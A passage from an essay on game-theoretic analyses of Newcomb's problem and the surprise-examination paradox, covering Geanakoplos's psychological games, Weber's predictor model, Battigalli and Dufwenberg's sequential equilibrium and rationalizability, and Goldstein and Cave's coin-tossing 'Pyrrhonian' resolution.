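Geanakoplos says that his analysis "cannot be couched in terms of the standard Nash framework". For Newcomb's problem, this is doubtful. The predictor does something: it either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and moves without seeing the man's choice. With the man's payoff first, the game is:

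| | Fill the box | Leave it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

The predictor's payoffs are the same as Column's in the earlier example, and the man's are arranged like Row's. Taking both boxes is the man's dominant strategy, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Without the small box, the predictor would fill the opaque one. An ordinary game, in which payoffs depend only on actions, thus leads to the same equilibrium and the same conclusion.

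The match is not quite complete. Like Row, the man could gain by committing to a random plan. If he one-boxed slightly more than half the time, he would average nearly $1,000,500. In the psychological game, he would average only about $500,500 with the same plan.

A small change removes the difference. The predictor now chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and puts 1,000,000x dollars in the box. The predictor loses (1 − x)² if the man takes one box and x² if he takes both, so it does best by setting x equal to the probability that he will take one box. The money in the box then matches the predictor's belief, as in the psychological game, but the man's payoff depends only on the two players' actions.

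Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, also treats the predictor as an ordinary player who wants to be right. In his model, the predictor first decides what to put in the box, and the man chooses without seeing the contents. With probability s, the predictor then sees his choice and can change what is in the box.

A predictor who sees the choice will fill the box if the man takes only that box and empty it if he takes both. If s is the probability that the predictor sees the choice, taking one box gains the man $1,000,000 × s on average and costs him $1,000, so he should take one box if s is at least 0.001. If s is lower, he should take both, and the predictor leaves the box empty from the start.

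In both cases, the predictor knows what probability the man assigns to his choice being seen, works out what he will do, and is always right. The man therefore can't tell from a perfect record whether he should take one box. Weber criticises earlier work for missing this connection. In 1972, Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit used a predictor that tries to maximise its chance of being correct, and they argued for one-boxing. But they took the predictor's accuracy as given, which Weber says is generally inconsistent with the equilibrium of their game.

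Weber's one-boxer has a reason that Nozick's story rules out, because in Nozick's story the contents are already settled. But in Weber's model, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing if the chooser thinks there is even one chance in a thousand that someone will change the contents after seeing his choice.

Economists have used the same structure for public policy. Weber describes an example that John Broome gave in 1989, in which a government decides whether to expand the money supply:

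| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Do not expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Expand | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

Expanding is better for the government whatever the public expects. The public can see this, so it expects expansion, and the result is inflation. A government that could not expand would get its second-best outcome instead. Weber connects this with Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that a government does worse when it cannot bind its future decisions.

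It is debatable whether this is a Newcomb problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* reports that Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and found that none of them qualified. The example still fits Geanakoplos's verdict closely, because neither the public nor the predictor in his equilibrium needs uncanny powers, only an understanding of the other player's incentives.

Psychological games do have one advantage here, because Nozick's story doesn't say what the predictor wants. Geanakoplos can require the predictor's belief to be correct, whereas an ordinary game must give the predictor a motive. That motive is a small addition, since any preference for being right will do. The hangman's paradox is a stronger case for the new framework, because turning it into an ordinary game would require paying the prisoner each morning for an accurate forecast of his own death.

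## How the paper was received and where its framework falls short

Few people have cited Geanakoplos's paper, and fewer have discussed it. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, listed two citations on a page updated in October 2025. At least four works mention the paper, but the index misses some because it mainly covers economics. Chow lists the paper in his bibliography of the surprise examination paradox. Wolpert and Benford include it, with the date 1997, in a list of work on Newcomb's problem. Battigalli and Dufwenberg name it in a footnote, among about a dozen applications of belief-dependent payoffs to specific problems.

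Ely and colleagues discuss Geanakoplos's paper at the greatest length, in four sentences. They summarise his result without testing it, then turn to the binding schedules of Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal.

Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla wrote that only a few works had applied game theory to the surprise exam, and they discussed several of them, but they neither mentioned nor cited Geanakoplos. When they concluded that the puzzle needs no new class of games, they were therefore answering Gilboa and Schmeidler. No detailed discussion of Geanakoplos's argument has come to light, including from 2025 and 2026.

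The framework behind the paper was received much better than the paper itself. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2020 survey describes how economists have used psychological games to study guilt, anger, reciprocity and the wish to look good. Economists have also found limits in the 1989 version of the framework. Nobody directed these criticisms at the hangman's paradox, but some apply directly to it.

### Beliefs that change during the week

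In the 1989 framework, payoffs can depend only on the beliefs players hold before the game begins. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a game of trust to show what this leaves out. Ann can end the game at once, which gives her and Bob $1 each, or she can trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, so that each gets $2, or grab all $4. Bob feels guilty about letting her down, so grabbing is worth only 4 − 5β to him, where β is his estimate of the probability she assigned to his sharing.

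Ann has reason to trust Bob only if she thinks the probability that he will share is at least 1/2. Bob can infer this when he sees her trust him, so β is then at least 1/2. Grabbing is therefore worth at most 1.5 to him, so he shares. The argument depends on what Bob believes after Ann moves, regardless of what he believed before.

The hangman's paradox has the same feature. If the executioner comes on Tuesday, the surprise depends on what the prisoner believed that morning, after Monday had passed without a hanging. This can often be calculated from what he believed on Sunday. If he gave Monday a probability of a and Tuesday a probability of b, then on Tuesday morning he should give that day a probability of

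b/(1 − a)

Under the best binding schedule for a five-day week, the probability that the prisoner is hanged is 0.258 for Monday and 0.226 for Tuesday, so if he survives Monday, his probability for Tuesday rises to 0.305.

Without a binding schedule, the prisoner is certain in equilibrium that he will die on Monday, so a is 1, b is 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The rules fill this gap in a two-day week, because a prisoner who is alive on the last morning knows he will die that day, but they don't fill it in a three-day week. Let r be the probability that a prisoner who had unexpectedly survived Monday would assign to dying on Tuesday. The executioner gets 0 by coming on Monday, because the prisoner is certain of it, and would get 1 − r by waiting until Tuesday. He is therefore willing to come on Monday only if r is 1. If r were 1/2, he would wait, and coming on Monday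 would not be an equilibrium. Yet the prisoner's Sunday beliefs about the date are compatible with any value of r.

### A belief for every morning

Battigalli and Dufwenberg solve this problem by giving each player a belief for every point the game could reach, including points he considers impossible. Write μ(E | F) for the probability he gives to E once he has observed F. These conditional beliefs must obey two main rules:

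1. μ(F | F) = 1. A player believes what he has observed.
2. μ(E | F) = μ(E | F′) × μ(F′ | F), whenever E can happen only if F′ does, and F′ only if F does.

The second rule is the ordinary rule for updating beliefs. Let F be the situation on Sunday, F′ the situation in which the prisoner is alive on Tuesday morning, and E a hanging on Tuesday. If he is certain on Sunday that he will die on Monday, the rule reduces to 0 = r × 0, where r is the probability he would assign on Tuesday morning to being hanged that day. This is true for every r, so the prisoner now has a belief for Tuesday, but the two rules don't determine it.

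Battigalli and Dufwenberg adapt a standard concept, sequential equilibrium, in which a strategy specifies what the executioner would do every morning, even one he doesn't expect to reach. The prisoner's belief each morning must match that strategy, and the executioner must choose the best option available from then on. Working back from the last day gives a probability of hanging of 1 on every morning, so r is 1 and the Monday hanging is an equilibrium after all. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also prove that such an equilibrium always exists if payoffs vary continuously with beliefs, as 1 − q does.

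The other restriction in the 1989 framework, to a player's own beliefs, matters less. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that replacing other people's initial beliefs with the player's estimates of them leaves the sequential equilibria unchanged. In one-stage games such as Newcomb's problem, the best replies also stay the same. The hangman's paradox is harder to fit because it unfolds over several days.

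The 1989 framework could account for surprise on Tuesday by letting a payoff depend on what the prisoner believes on Sunday about the executioner's whole plan, including what he would do on Tuesday if he had not come on Monday. The prisoner can have this belief even if he is certain he will die on Monday. But Tuesday's surprise would then be measured against a belief formed on Sunday, and a prisoner who unexpectedly survived Monday may well have changed his mind about the executioner.

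### When beliefs can be wrong

Sequential equilibrium assumes that players treat an unexpected move as a slip, so it never alters their view of what the other player believes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider this assumption questionable, especially in psychological games. In the trust game, for example, it allows an equilibrium in which Ann isn't expected to trust Bob and Bob thinks she expects him to grab (β = 0). If she trusts him anyway, he goes on thinking this, although trusting him would make no sense if she expected him to grab.

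This particular assumption may matter little in the prisoner's case. If he wakes up alive on Tuesday and looks for a motive, he may suspect that the executioner waited to surprise him that day. He would then expect to die on Tuesday, so r would again equal 1.

A more important limitation is that equilibrium requires players' beliefs to be correct. Battigalli and Dufwenberg see little reason to assume that people will coordinate on an equilibrium in a psychological game. Players can learn from experience how others act, but they usually can't observe afterwards what others believed. Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore also define a weaker standard, rationalizability, which requires players to be rational, to believe that the others are rational, to believe that the others believe this, and so on, but allows them to be wrong about what will happen.

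By this standard the executioner can succeed, even in a two-day week:

- The executioner thinks the prisoner does not expect him on Monday, so he comes on Monday.
- The prisoner indeed does not expect him. He thinks the executioner will wait until Tuesday, in the belief that the prisoner is certain of Monday.
- An executioner with that belief would earn 0 on either day, so he might as well wait.
- A prisoner would be certain of Monday if he thought the executioner expected to catch him off guard, which is what the real executioner thinks.

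The beliefs support one another, everyone is rational and thinks the others are too, and the prisoner is completely surprised. The argument is weakest where it relies on an executioner who waits only because he has nothing to lose. If everyone assumes that an indifferent executioner comes at once, the prisoner is again certain that he will come on Monday. Geanakoplos's claim that the executioner "cannot surprise him at all" therefore holds in equilibrium, but under weaker assumptions it depends on how people expect an indifferent executioner to behave.

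### Reasoning that never settles

Some philosophers see this kind of circling as the core of both puzzles. In *Reeling and A-Reasoning* (2004), Peter Cave describes pupils who reel between expecting an examination and expecting none, and choosers who reel between taking one box and taking two. He argues that both paradoxes require a conclusion under conditions that guarantee the reasoning never ends, so even an infinite god could not reach one.

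A year earlier, Goldstein's *Examining boxing and toxin* had compared the two puzzles with a third, which Greg Kavka published in 1983. In Kavka's puzzle, someone offers you a fortune if you intend to drink a toxin that will make you painfully ill but do no lasting harm. You can keep the money whether or not you drink it. Once you have the money you have no reason to drink, and because you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Goldstein concluded that only an irrational person can win any of the three games, and that someone who tries to become irrational to win the prize is still too rational.

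The two philosophers then joined forces. Goldstein and Cave (2008), in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination and Newcomb's Puzzle*, give all three games to a player called Harry, who wants to win a jackpot. Their notes don't mention Geanakoplos. In each game, Harry has to combine an attitude with an event that conflicts with it:

| Puzzle | Harry must | And yet |
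|---|---|---|
| Toxin | intend to drink | not drink |
| Surprise examination | be justified in not expecting the exam | sit the exam |
| Newcomb's problem | want to take one box | take both |

Harry wants the jackpot, so he wants the whole combination. In Newcomb's problem, this means he wants to take both boxes, which conflicts with wanting to take only one. When he settles on both, he realises that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so he leans towards one box. But then the million is probably there, so he might as well take both.

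This diagnosis differs from Geanakoplos's, in which the reasoning does end, but with a bad outcome for the player. Geanakoplos has the stronger argument on Newcomb's problem. Harry keeps changing his mind because he switches assumptions halfway through. When he turns to one box, he supposes that the prediction follows his inclination, and when he turns back to both, he holds the prediction fixed. Either assumption gives a definite answer if he sticks to it. Goldstein and Cave agree that Harry should take one box if he wants the most money on average, and they find a quandary only because he wants the jackpot.

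The surprise examination is less clear-cut. In the executioner's game, the circling can stop once the prisoner is certain of Monday, because the executioner then gains nothing by changing the day. But rational players need not reach that point, as the circle of mistaken beliefs shows.

### Tossing a coin

Goldstein and Cave propose giving up on the reasoning and relying on chance, a solution they call Pyrrhonian, after the ancient sceptic Pyrrho. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right about 99% of the time. They say the contestant, Harry, should toss a coin to decide between one box and two. They argue that the predictor can then do no better than guess at random, so Harry has a one in four chance of winning $1,010,000, compared with about one in 200 for ordinary contestants.

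However, using the coin lowers Harry's average winnings. His four equally likely results are $1,010,000, $1,000,000, $10,000 and nothing, an average of $505,000, while a contestant who takes one box averages about $990,000. Goldstein and Cave accept that the coin may not be worth it in money, but say this is irrelevant to someone who only wants the jackpot.

Even for winning the jackpot, Harry does better with a coin that slightly favours taking one box than with a fair coin, because a predictor who wants to be right will then always put in the million. The same holds in the ordinary-game version of Newcomb's problem. If the coin selects one box 51% of the time, he wins the jackpot 49% of the time and averages $1,004,900. Nozick's rule against randomising would rule out both coins.

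Goldstein and Cave come closest to Geanakoplos when they explain why tossing the coin is not enough. If the result is to take one box, Harry will be tempted to take both anyway, and the predictor can detect that weakness and leave the box empty. Harry therefore has to bind himself to the result, and they suggest that he tell the show's producer not to consult him after the toss, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. The executioner needs the same kind of restraint when the result of his toss is to wait until Tuesday.

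In their examination game the player is the pupil, who enjoys surprises and hopes to have one, so they do not offer that remedy to the person giving the surprise. A coin is of little use to the pupil, because he can't choose what to believe by tossing it. They suggest instead that he set off fire alarms or drop banana skins in the teacher's path, so that he has some reason to doubt the exam will happen, but that he take care not to prevent it.
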